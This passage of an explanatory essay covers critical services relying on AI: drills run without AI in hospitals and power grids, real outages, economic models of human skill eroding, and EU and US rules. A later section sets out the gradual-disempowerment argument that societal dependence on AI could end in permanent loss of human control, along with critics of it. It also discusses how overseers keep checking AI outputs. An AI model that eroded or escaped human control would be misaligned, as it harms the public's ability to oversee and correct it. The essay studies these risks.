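This hospital group needs three more readers, an arrangement with another hospital, or an advance decision about which 150 scans a day can wait. More training in reading scans would do little to help. An eight-hour drill might not reveal the shortage of readers, because it would leave only about 50 scans unread, which the readers could clear by staying late.

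### Errors, time and the share of staff drilled

The *error rate* without AI is hard to measure in a single drill. The nine readers would get through 1,350 scans in 72 hours. If a tenth of those show something serious, 135 scans have a finding to miss. Readers who miss 4% of these findings would miss about five, and readers who miss 8% would miss about eleven. Chance alone can easily move either figure by three, so the organisers can't reliably distinguish the two rates from one drill. To get a more reliable measurement, they can add old scans with known answers or combine the results of several drills.

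*Time to stable manual control* runs from the moment the AI fails until the service settles within its normal limits and stays there, for example for half an hour. The clock has to start at the failure, because starting it when someone announces the drill leaves out the time people need to notice that something is wrong.

The *share of staff drilled* is the proportion of potential on-duty staff who have personally worked through a drill in the past year. If a control room has five crews and drills one each year, four-fifths of the operators will not have practised that year. The count should include night staff, temporary staff and the managers who would have to make decisions.

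### The 72-hour proposal

One proposal from the AI safety field is that institutions in critical sectors should prove they can run for 72 hours without AI while keeping errors within agreed limits. The test is meant to show whether people have practised the fallback or it exists only in a manual. The argument for the proposal is based on reasoning and a hypothetical example of a chemical plant, not on a trial.

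A three-day exercise can expose problems that a single afternoon would not, because it includes nights and several shift changes, people get tired, and a backlog has time to grow. It would also last at least as long as two of the outages described earlier, the FAA's (under five hours) and the NSA's (three days). But Fable 5 was unavailable for eighteen days, and after that long the readers in the example would have been 2,700 scans behind.

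Requiring every drill to last the same length of time is also too blunt. For a task where harm begins after half an hour, practising the first hour many times would be better than running one long exercise. A service that can close for a week without hurting anyone may not need the exercise. "Without AI" is also hard to define, since a control room can switch off its own forecast but not any AI its weather service uses. And passing a drill in April is weak evidence that a crew will be ready in October if half its members have changed.

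The proposal makes more sense as a planning figure than as a live test. A power company could switch off the real AI for two hours, run three days of a heat wave on a simulator, and calculate the backlog for longer outages from the number of cases people handled. It could then take the required outage length for each function from its dependence map.

### What grid operators do by hand

Operators have to keep the grid's frequency close to 60 hertz in North America and 50 in Europe. If demand exceeds generation, the generators slow down and the frequency drops. Ordinary automatic controls correct small imbalances every few seconds. For larger ones, operators phone power stations to ask for more or less output, start reserves, reroute power around an overloaded line and, as a last resort, cut off some customers.

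Operators who lose an AI forecast still have all of these tools. Losing SCADA, the control system that collects readings and sends commands, is far worse because operators then have to get readings by phone and send crews to work the switches.

AI is moving closer to the decisions that operators make. ERCOT lists emergency recommendations as a possible future use, and Kroposki describes a generative AI tool that adds locations, priorities and action times to SCADA alarms. Progress may be slower than such plans imply. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), based on trials at a large grid operator in the eastern United States, warns that the technology will take time to reach its potential.

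Operators who have always used an alarm tool of this kind to sort alarms by priority would need drills in which they work from the raw list when many alarms arrive at once.

### How a dead grid is restarted

Most power stations need outside electricity to start, because they use it to run pumps, fans and controls. After a complete blackout, operators begin with *blackstart* units, such as some hydroelectric plants, which can start without it. They use one to energise a line, called a *cranking path*, to a larger station so that it can start too.

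Operators also have to connect customers as they restore power, because generators need some load to run steadily. If they connect too many at once, the frequency drops and the generators may shut down again. A common rule of thumb is to add no more than about 5% of the running capacity at a time, so operators with 200 megawatts running would add at most 10. But demand may be higher than usual, because refrigerators and heaters that have been off for hours all start together.

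This produces several islands of live grid. Before joining two of them, operators have to match the frequency, voltage and timing of their alternating currents, or the connection can damage equipment. Nuclear plants get priority because they need outside power for cooling.

None of this requires AI, but it requires considerable skill that operators rarely use, so it's a useful precedent for drills without AI.

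### What North American standards require

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the high-voltage grid. Its *Operations Personnel Training* covers operators' skills, *System Restoration from Blackstart Resources* and *System Restoration Coordination* cover restarting the grid, and *Loss of Control Center Functionality* covers moving to a backup control room. FERC, the US energy regulator, has approved the versions described here of the last three standards. Operators must also hold a NERC certificate, which they keep through continuing education.

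| Requirement | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Check that each operator can do each assigned real-time task | Once, and within six months of a change to the task |
| Emergency training on a simulator, where the operator's part of the grid has certain critical limits | No interval given |
| Restoration training for control-room operators | Every year |
| Restoration training for field crews with unusual switching tasks | Two hours every two years |
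| Regional restoration drills, exercises or simulations | Two a year, with each company in the plan asked to join at least once every two years |
| Test of each blackstart unit | Every three years |
| Check that the restoration plan would work | Every five years |
| Test of the backup control room | Every year, for at least two hours |

These rules are much stricter than any that apply to most AI users, but they leave gaps. An operator who demonstrated a task ten years ago doesn't have to demonstrate it again unless the task changes, although Tatel and Ackerman's figures suggest that an unused skill can fade within months. A regulator could reasonably treat handing a task to AI as a change and require a new check, though the standard doesn't mention AI.

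NERC requires the backup control room to be ready within two hours of losing the main one and forbids the two from depending on each other, but this doesn't clearly stop both from depending on the same AI supplier. A company could pass its yearly test with the AI running in the backup room throughout, so passing wouldn't show how the crew copes without it. The test also only has to last two hours, which is far too short to include a shift change or a second daily forecast.

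NERC's *Reliability Standards Development Plan 2027-2029* (2026), a draft from August, lists AI tools, cloud services and large computing loads among the subjects that will take up most of NERC's work over the next three years. But none of the 22 open projects it names has AI in its title. NERC has also put off its periodic review of the operator training standard, which took effect in July 2016, partly because nobody has reported problems with it. The lack of reports is weak reassurance about AI, because a company that never tests its operators without AI would have no problem to report.

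### Ukraine in December 2015

On 23 December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations. About 225,000 customers lost power. The attackers also locked operators out of their computers, erased files, disabled devices that carried commands to substations and flooded a call centre with calls.

The companies stopped relying on the control system and sent crews to close the breakers by hand. They restored power within about six hours, but more than two months later their control centres still weren't fully working.

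This recovery was possible because the breakers had manual controls that crews could reach and knew how to use. The number of crews also mattered. If ten crews had to cover 50 substations and each visit took 45 minutes including the drive, the last customers would have power after three and three-quarter hours. With five crews, it would take seven and a half hours. A company that has removed the manual controls, or cut its crews because remote switching works so well, can't recover this way, however skilled its operators are.

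The attackers had also targeted the means of recovery, including the phones. A drill meant to prepare for an attack is therefore too easy if the phones and the login system keep working.

### Spain and Portugal in April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power after rising voltage set off a chain of disconnections. According to ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, Spain was receiving power from France over one line within eleven minutes and from Morocco within about half an hour. Several Spanish hydroelectric plants also began starting up without power from the grid.

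Restoring power was harder in Portugal because its only neighbour on the grid, Spain, had also lost power. Two of Portugal's blackstart plants failed at first and did not start until 16:11 and 17:26. The first line from Spain came back at 18:36, which sped up the work. Operators finished restoring the Portuguese transmission grid at 00:22, roughly twelve hours after the blackout, and the Spanish one at about 4:00, roughly fifteen and a half hours after it.

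Operators in both countries successfully carried out plans for an event that hardly any of them could have experienced. But the restart relied on help from countries that still had power and on equipment that didn't always start first time. An organisation that plans to borrow staff or capacity from a neighbour when its AI fails should run at least one drill in which the neighbour has lost the same AI, and another in which the first fallback fails to start.

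### What hospitals do when computers fail

Hospitals already practise for the loss of their electronic records. Under a typical *downtime procedure*, staff switch to printed forms and consult a recent copy of the records on a few computers with emergency power. Messengers carry test results to the wards. When the system returns, staff type in everything they wrote on paper.

Long outages are common enough to justify drills. In a 2014 survey of US health institutions by Dean Sittig and colleagues, 70% of those that replied had lost access to their electronic records for more than eight hours at least once in three years. Ethan Larsen and colleagues (2018) examined 76 reports of safety problems linked to such outages. In nearly half of them, the hospital had no procedure for the task or staff had not followed it.

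The worst outages come from ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays. Christian Dameff and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments in San Diego while a neighbouring hospital group was recovering from an attack that lasted about four weeks. Neither department had been attacked, but their daily visits rose by 15% and ambulance arrivals by 35%. The median wait went from 21 to 31 minutes, and the number of patients who left without being seen rose from 158 to 360. A hospital that plans to send patients elsewhere when its AI fails is relying on nearby hospitals that may not have room.

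Evidence on deaths is more tentative. Claire McGlave, Hannah Neprash and Sayeh Nikpay compared American hospitals before and after ransomware attacks. Among patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for older people, about 3 in 100 would normally die in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already in hospital when an attack began. The researchers estimated that attacks killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. Looking only at patients admitted before an attack makes the comparison fairer, because a hospital under attack turns some patients away and those it admits may be sicker than usual. The estimate is still uncertain because the number of attacks was small.

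An attack on a supplier can do similar damage. In June 2024, ransomware struck Synnovis, which runs blood tests for several London hospitals. The hospitals postponed more than 10,000 outpatient appointments and 1,710 operations. King's College Hospital later found that a long wait for a blood test result had contributed to a patient's death. The hospitals' staff were as skilled as before, but they couldn't get the results they needed.

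These figures almost certainly overstate what would happen if a hospital lost only its AI, because ransomware can take away records, laboratory results and sometimes phones. They're more useful as evidence of how long an outage can last and how far its effects spread.

### Drills for the loss of AI in hospitals

Hospitals seem to rarely hold drills for losing AI specifically. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published guidance on using AI responsibly. Its seven elements include governance, monitoring, safety reporting and staff training, but not drills with the AI switched off.

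An ordinary downtime drill is a poor substitute for a drill without AI. When the records system fails, everyone knows within minutes, and someone declares a downtime. If only the AI that sorts head scans by urgency fails, every screen still works and the scans still arrive in a different order, so staff might not think to declare a downtime. Printed forms won't help either, because they give staff a place to write but don't help them find urgent patients.

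A hospital could start by adding an AI failure to the downtime drills it already runs. In one exercise, the records system would keep working while the AI that sorts scans stopped. In another, the radiology manager would learn in the morning that the AI had been missing bleeds since an update the previous evening, and would have to decide which overnight scans to have reread. That decision requires a list of every scan the AI handled and who has read each one since, which the hospital may discover it can't produce.

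### How drills mislead

Scheduled drills give people time to prepare. Clayton Whitacre, an engineer at the utility Great River Energy, took part in many drills for moving to a backup control room before experiencing a real move. In *Adding Realism to Back-up Control Center Drills*, published by the regional grid reliability organisation MRO, he recalls that the drills lacked realism. Before a drill, staff checked that the servers were running and the network paths were open, and the right people were already on site. In the real event, there was no time for any of that, and someone had to decide whether to move at all while still gathering information.

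Holding the drill on a quiet day or with the best staff can distort the result just as much. The table uses the 600 scans again, with invented variations.

| Conditions of the drill | Scans arriving a day | Scans read a day | Unread after 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days, usual readers | 600 | 9 × 50 = 450 | 450 |
| Quiet holiday period | 440 | 440 | 0 |
| The nine fastest readers | 600 | 9 × 60 = 540 | 180 |
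| Two extra readers, because the date was known | 600 | 11 × 50 = 550 | 150 |
| Busy winter days, one reader ill | 660 | 8 × 50 = 400 | 780 |

The same department could report no backlog or nearly 800 unread scans, depending on how busy it was during the drill. Managers have good reason to prefer quiet periods, because patients are safer then. A drill report should therefore state how many cases arrived, who was on duty and how much notice they had, so that readers can estimate what would have happened on a worse day.

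People also behave differently when they know an observer is timing them. They may skip breaks and work at a pace they couldn't keep up for three days. If the drill is long enough, comparing the first few hours with the last few gives some indication of whether the pace was sustainable.

Surprise drills would remove much of the distortion, but Whitacre advises against them for real moves to a backup site, because the instability and chaos could outweigh the benefits. He suggests instead that, before the next scheduled drill, everyone who would be involved sit around a table and work through a burst pipe or a bad software patch. They say who could order the move, what that person would need to know, who would have to travel and what would happen if a key person couldn't be reached at night. This takes a few hours and endangers nobody. It can't show whether people would do what they say, so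 it should supplement a practical drill.

### The risk to the public

A live drill deliberately makes a service worse for a while, and the people it might harm haven't agreed to that. Its benefit comes only if the AI later fails. If a long outage has probability *p* each year, a yearly drill would prevent *b* serious errors in such an outage, and the drill itself causes *d*, the drill reduces harm only if

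*pb* > *d*.

If the chance of a long outage is 10% a year and a drill would prevent five serious errors during one, the drill prevents an average of half a serious error a year. A live drill that causes one extra serious error each year would then do more harm than good.

Organisers can greatly reduce *d*. In a hospital, the AI can keep reading every scan with its results hidden from the readers, and alert an observer when a reader signs off a scan that it flagged. The organisers can also end the drill when 50 scans are waiting, which would take about eight hours on the figures above. A grid operator can start extra power stations beforehand, or have a second crew work from live data in a room that can't send commands. Each precaution makes the drill less realistic. For instance, the hidden AI would catch mistakes that nobody would catch in an outage, so the observer has to count those as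 errors even though no patient was harmed.

It's therefore reasonable to use live drills mainly to find broken connections, missing passwords and confusion about who decides, which tend to show up within an hour or two on a quiet day. As with individual practice, staff should work through hard cases on a simulator or from old records. An organisation that has never worked without its AI and has no simulator may be an exception, because a short live drill with the AI ready to resume is probably safer for its customers than working without it for the first time in a real outage.

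Real outages test staff without notice or added risk. When ChatGPT and Claude were both down on the morning of 3 September 2026, any organisation that relied on them could have recorded how long its staff took to adjust to working without them, how many cases they handled and what they got wrong. Someone on each shift has to know that recording this is their job and start in the first few minutes, the part of an outage that planned drills reproduce least well.

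## Dependence across a whole society and what the law requires

A hospital that passes all its own drills can still be overwhelmed if every hospital nearby loses the same AI on the same day. Suppose a region has ten hospitals and can cope while one or two of them are without their AI, because the others take the overflow. Ten suppliers sell a suitable product, and the best product fails on two days a year while each of the others fails on three. Every hospital sensibly buys the best, but then all ten lose their AI on the same two days each year, and the region can't cope. If the hospitals had bought ten different products that failed independently, three or more would be without AI on the same day only about once in 50 years.

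None of the ten hospitals would see this danger in its own figures. A hospital that bought a worse product for variety would have an extra bad day a year, and much of the benefit would go to patients at neighbouring hospitals. The supplier may also have little reason to prevent a shared failure if its contracts limit what it owes each customer.

*Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) describes AI spreading through American infrastructure, driven by investment that goes to a handful of companies. It also points out that AI in turn depends on data centres, electricity, water and telecommunications. A long power cut could therefore shut down the AI that helps to restore the power.

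Buying from several suppliers gives only partial protection. The suppliers may share a model or a cloud, as Cloud Security Alliance's *How AI Is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency* warns, and one government order can cut off all of a model's users, as happened with Fable 5.

### Why a firm lets skill go

People who can work without the AI would soften a shared failure, but employers may not find it worthwhile to keep them in practice. In Singh and colleagues' model, a firm chooses in each of two periods how far to involve a worker whose unaided skill, *s*, is below the AI's capability, *α*. Involvement, *h*, runs from 0 (the AI does everything) to 1. While the AI works, the share of tasks completed correctly is

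*α* + *δh*(*s* − *α*),

where *δ* measures how much the worker's involvement affects the result. Because *s* is smaller than *α*, involving the worker lowers output. In return, it changes the worker's skill in the next period to

*s* + (1 − *π*)[*h*(*φπ* + *γ*) − *γ*](*α* − *s*),

where *π* is the chance that the AI fails, *φ* is the speed of learning and *γ* is the speed at which unused skill erodes.

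This example assumes an AI that fails a tenth of the time and completes 95% of tasks correctly when it is working, and a worker who completes 85% correctly alone. It uses *δ* = 0.5, *φ* = 0.5 and *γ* = 0.3, from one of the paper's illustrations. The results for 1,000 tasks in each period are as follows.

| | Worker fully involved at first | Worker not involved at first |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed correctly in the first period | 895 | 940 |
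| Worker's unaided skill in the second period | 85.5% | 82.3% |
| Tasks completed correctly in the second period, with the worker used only when the AI fails | 940 | 937 |

The firm gives up 45 correct tasks now to gain about three later. That is worth doing only if a mistake made while the AI is down costs at least 14 times as much as an ordinary one. Suppose it costs 20 times as much, but patients or other companies bear half of that. Society would then gain from keeping the worker in practice, but the firm would lose money.

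The two ways in which AI improves have different effects. If workers can't change employer, future capability doesn't affect how much the firm invests in skill, because it needs the worker only when the AI fails. Reliability matters a great deal. To keep skill from falling, the firm has to set involvement at

*h* = *γ*/(*φπ* + *γ*),

which is 0.86 when the AI fails a tenth of the time and 0.98 when it fails one time in a hundred. A more reliable AI thus makes skill harder to maintain while giving the firm less reason to maintain it.

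These results depend on the assumption that workers learn most from an AI that sometimes fails. A hospital can maintain its radiologists' skill by having them practise on old scans, however reliable the AI is, although it still has to pay for their time.

### When trained workers can leave

Workers who change jobs take their skills with them. Singh and colleagues add a second, identical firm that pays the same wages, so workers choose between the two partly by how much each job will teach them.

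Whether workers can leave affects which of them a firm keeps in practice. If they can't, the firm concentrates on the least skilled, who have the most to learn and cost the least to bring up to a useful level. If they can, the firm also has to attract workers, so it has reason to favour those whose skill is already close to the AI's. Involving them reduces output only slightly, and they gain the most in future wages. A hospital that did this might keep its best readers in practice while weaker colleagues, who may be the ones on duty at night, lost their skills.

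Competition for staff can therefore encourage training, but it can also discourage it. If workers care little about what a job teaches them, firms invest less than they would if nobody could leave. In one worked case, a firm that involves its workers fully earns 7.465 per worker, while a rival that doesn't involve them at all earns 7.732, because it later benefits from the skill the first firm paid for. That case uses extreme parameters, with the AI failing 72% of the time in the first period and 48% in the second. It proves that free-riding can be profitable, but not how often it is. If free-riding turned out to be common among hospitals, they could share the cost of training through a levy, so that no hospital gained by leaving training to the others.

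### The augmentation trap

Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, ask who decides how much a worker uses AI. In their model, skill depends on practice. Someone who uses AI for a share *u* of the work ends up with

*Ŝ* = *S̄*(1 − *u*),

where *S̄* is the most skill that person could reach. An analyst who uses AI half the time eventually has half the skill they might have had.

Even someone who foresees this loss may accept it, because the extra output comes immediately and the decline later. Caosun and Aral call the result *steady-state loss* if the worker ends up less productive than before the AI arrived. They use *augmentation trap* only when the worker's whole working life goes worse than it would have without AI. Workers can fall into the trap when a manager who cares less about the distant future chooses for them, but not when they choose for themselves, since they could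 refuse the AI.

In the paper's example, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 0.14. The worker's skill settles at 0.75 of its potential under the manager's choice and 0.86 under the worker's own. Small differences like this have large effects in some versions of the model, where the AI helps weak workers much more than strong ones. Workers who start below a certain skill level then use the AI more and more until they have no skill left, while those who start above that level reach their full potential.

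The formula for skill probably overstates the decline in jobs where people still do most of the work alongside the AI, such as colonoscopy, where the Japanese study found no decline. The model is also too optimistic in assuming that the AI never stops working. It includes only the effect of skill on everyday output and leaves out the emergencies in which a hospital or power company would need skill most.

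*Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, in which AI help lowers the long-run level of skill across a workforce and can reduce total output. The model assumes that AI help replaces human effort one for one. Some of the experiments described earlier contradict this assumption, because people who asked an AI for explanations learned more than people who had no AI.

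*The Capability Transfer* (2026) extends Caosun and Aral's argument from one worker to everyone a firm employs. Ordinary accounts would not reveal the trap, because output rises at first whether or not skill is collapsing, and the wage bill falls whether or not newcomers are still learning. No one person's results show that a generation of staff has stopped learning, and the paper therefore argues for regularly testing people without AI.

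### Paying people to stay alert

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, studied the cost of getting people to check an AI that is nearly always right. Their "human-AI contracting paradox" is that this cost rises as the AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a rational firm may respond by delaying the AI, accepting its occasional failures, or preferring a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged.

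Suppose checking an answer takes a reviewer $1 worth of effort and always reveals a mistake, and the employer pays a reward for every correct answer. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, checking raises the reviewer's chance of being paid from 90% to 100%, so the reward must be at least $10 to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong one time in a thousand, the reward must be at least $1,000, because a reviewer who approves everything unread will nearly always be paid anyway.

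*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves this in general. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment must be at least *C*/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate and *C* depends on how much effort the employer wants. Other formulas based only on accuracy may slow the increase, but the required payment still grows without limit as the AI's errors become rarer.

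They propose planting errors in a known share of the AI's answers and paying a bonus for each one caught. If one answer in 50 contains a planted error, a $50 bonus makes the $1 check worthwhile however good the AI is, and the employer pays about $1 per answer. Mitchell and colleagues suggested planted errors as a test of attention, but here they also give people a reason to be attentive.

Few doctors or grid operators are paid for each correct answer, and many would check the AI's work out of professional duty or fear of blame. Knowledge at Wharton maintains that professional norms alone aren't enough, but a model that assumes workers are self-interested can't establish that. The model does show a risk that managers easily miss, which is that a firm can pay to keep its staff skilled, as in Singh and colleagues' model, and still have nobody checking when the AI goes wrong.

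### Losing the people who could teach

A skill that has faded in one hospital can be relearned from another, but it is much harder to recover once it has faded everywhere. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts direct AI well because they built their judgement without it, and that fewer and fewer people could replace them. In 1983, Bainbridge had the same worry about automated plants.

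Suppose a country needs 1,000 people who can read head scans without AI, and that each expert can train two others over five years, who can then do the same. If 400 experts remain, there will be 1,200 after five years. If only 20 remain, there will be 60 after five years, 180 after ten and 540 after fifteen, so reaching 1,000 will take nearly twenty years even if nobody retires. Old scans, textbooks and simulators would shorten that, provided somebody has kept them and they still match the equipment in use. An AI might do some of the teaching, unless people need to learn because it has been withdrawn.

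A society can start losing human skill before AI is good enough to do the job. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) calls this "anticipatory disinvestment". If students and hospitals expect AI to read scans in ten years, fewer students will train as radiologists and hospitals will spend less on training them. The resulting shortage makes the AI more necessary.

Meanwhile, switching the AI off becomes harder. The nine readers in the earlier drill example fell behind by 150 scans a day without AI. If their hospitals cut the team to six because the AI made them faster, the backlog would grow by 300 a day. A regulator who found a dangerous fault in the AI would then have to choose between leaving it on and letting patients wait. The supplier would know this, and so would have less reason to fear an order to withdraw it. Pendleton and colleagues urge governments and companies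 to act before AI is so deeply embedded that its adoption is too hard to reverse.

No one knows whether such a decline could become irreversible. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that human reasoning could pass a tipping point beyond which no stable level remains, but only for some values of the model's parameters. The paper describes irreversible decline as a hypothesis. Most experiments so far have followed people for hours or months, whereas the argument is about changes over decades.

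### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies and governments serve people reasonably well partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI takes over most of that work, the need disappears, and so does much of the pressure to look after people's interests.

A society can become dependent on AI without anyone planning it. A company that insists on close human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that does so may fall behind its rivals. Dependence in one part of society also makes it harder to resist in others. Companies that grow rich from AI can spend more on influencing the law, and a government funded by taxes from AI needs its citizens' consent less. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which are less answerable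 to their people as a result. They think this process could end in a permanent loss of human control, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent it.

Critical systems are a small but important part of the argument about society's dependence on AI. Staff who can run a power grid by hand can also refuse an order, and a government that can do without an AI can reject its supplier's terms. But the full argument assumes that AI will outperform people at nearly everything, which goes far beyond a hospital struggling when its AI scan reader is down. Each step in the argument is plausible, but none has been measured.

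The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is more cautious. It discusses risks to human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. It points to early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. This evidence is about individuals and supports only the first steps of Kulveit and colleagues' argument.

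Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only the feedback that makes things worse. Society in these scenarios slides towards disaster without serious opposition, but people have often fought over new technologies and changed their course. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compares an invention to an open door that people may decline to walk through. New York's audit of its utilities' use of AI is a modest example of the resistance these scenarios leave out.

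The objection is persuasive for visible changes such as mass unemployment, but weaker for a slow loss of skill. People are unlikely to protest against a loss that appears in no accounts and causes no trouble until the AI fails. Tests and drills done without AI therefore matter politically, because they produce the evidence that opponents would need.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to transform society, but only as fast as people and organisations can change. Two of them had earlier compared AI to electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. They also warn against protecting existing jobs and procedures for their own sake, such as by resisting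 self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

This position fits the evidence on critical systems better than either extreme. Slow adoption gives a hospital time to test its staff and find a second supplier, but this helps only if the hospital does so. The article announces a new research organisation and sets out its agenda, but it doesn't specify which skills to preserve or who should pay for them.

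### When losing a skill is harmless

Societies have given up many skills without regret. Few people can now shoe a horse or extract a square root by hand, and the time once spent learning these skills has gone to better uses. Anyone who wants to preserve a skill should therefore have to explain what would go wrong without it.

Calculators show why some losses of human skill are safe. Millions of them work separately, so they don't all fail at once, and no supplier or government can switch them off remotely. If one breaks, its owner can borrow another. A hospital's AI may do its job just as well as a calculator does, but thousands of hospitals that rely on the same system could lose it within hours.

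Time matters as well. As in a single organisation, a skill can safely lapse only if people could relearn it before harm began.

A society also doesn't need everyone to keep a skill, as long as enough people keep it and can teach it. In the 2000s, the US Navy largely stopped training its officers to navigate by the stars. It brought the lessons back about ten years later because of concern about attacks on satellite navigation. Restoring them was fairly easy because the method still worked, the textbooks still existed and the country's merchant marine academy had kept teaching the subject.

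The dangerous losses of skill are therefore those where the replacement can fail for everyone at once, harm would begin before people could relearn the work, and nobody has kept practised staff in reserve. Reading urgent head scans could come to meet all three conditions, but drafting routine letters almost certainly never will, even though far more people now use AI for letters.

### The EU AI Act

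The European Union's AI Act is the broadest law on the subject. It classes certain uses of AI as high-risk, including as a safety component in road traffic or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. Article 14 requires suppliers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" and to bring the system "to a halt in a safe state". They must also be made aware of automation bias, which the law names explicitly.

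Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be resilient to errors and faults. Suppliers may achieve this through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so a backup is optional. Under Article 26, organisations that use the AI must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority".

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, and the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals and power companies can install a great deal of AI before the duties apply.

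Even when they apply, the rules will leave large gaps. A stop button helps only if the service can safely stop, and an intensive-care unit can't. The Act's introductory text describes safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property, such as water-pressure monitors, so a forecast used to decide which power stations will run may not count as one. Someone can also be competent to supervise an AI without being able to do its work. For example, a radiologist might understand the product's limits but have forgotten how to find a small bleed without it.

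### The EU's rules for finance

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms in the EU since 17 January 2025, goes further on suppliers. It covers digital services in general and doesn't single out AI. A firm that buys such a service for a critical function must have a plan for leaving the supplier without disrupting its business. The plan must be "sufficiently tested and reviewed periodically", and the firm must identify alternatives, which can include bringing the work back in-house. The firm must also test its continuity plans, including the switch to backup systems, at least once a year.

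DORA also treats dependence on the same few suppliers as a public problem. Before signing a contract, a firm has to consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace. European regulators can designate a supplier as critical to the whole financial sector, inspect it and fine it if it doesn't cooperate. Their first list, from November 2025, names 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of them is primarily an AI model developer, though some banks use AI models through the cloud providers on the list.

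Regulators could apply the same approach to hospitals and power grids, where a shared failure would do more immediate harm. They would also need to add a requirement about staff skills, because a bank can satisfy DORA by showing that it can switch AI suppliers, even if none of its staff could assess a loan without AI.

### Guidance for industrial control

The guidance on AI in industrial equipment that CISA and its partner agencies published in December 2025 pays the most attention to human skill. It warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training to preserve those skills. It also advises operators to keep a person in charge of important decisions, to design systems so that the AI can fail without stopping the process, and not to let language models make safety decisions.

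This is good advice, but the law does not require water companies to follow it, and those that do decide for themselves how much training is enough.

### Whether any rule requires proof

None of these three texts requires an organisation to prove that its people can still do the work without AI. The nearest equivalents are older, narrower rules that require American airline pilots to fly by hand in a simulator and grid operators to test their backup control rooms every year. Most other users of AI can meet their obligations with documents, training records and a named supervisor. Green's warning that oversight rules can create a false sense of security applies here, because a hospital can have all of these in order even if nobody there could do the work without AI.

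A rule that did require proof could be fairly simple. For each function where harm would begin quickly, a regulator could choose staff at random and test them, without AI, on old cases with known answers. Testing about 100 radiologists across a region would show what share of them reach the required standard, to within about ten percentage points. Nobody would have to switch off an AI that was treating patients. The test would also detect the workforce-wide decline in skill that *The Capability Transfer* says no firm's accounts reveal.

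Hospitals would have to release busy staff for such a test, and some would train them for the test and little else. A good result would not show whether a hospital had enough readers to handle a full day's scans. But a shared requirement would remove one of the obstacles in Singh and colleagues' model, because a hospital that paid to keep its staff in practice would no longer be competing with neighbours that did not have to.
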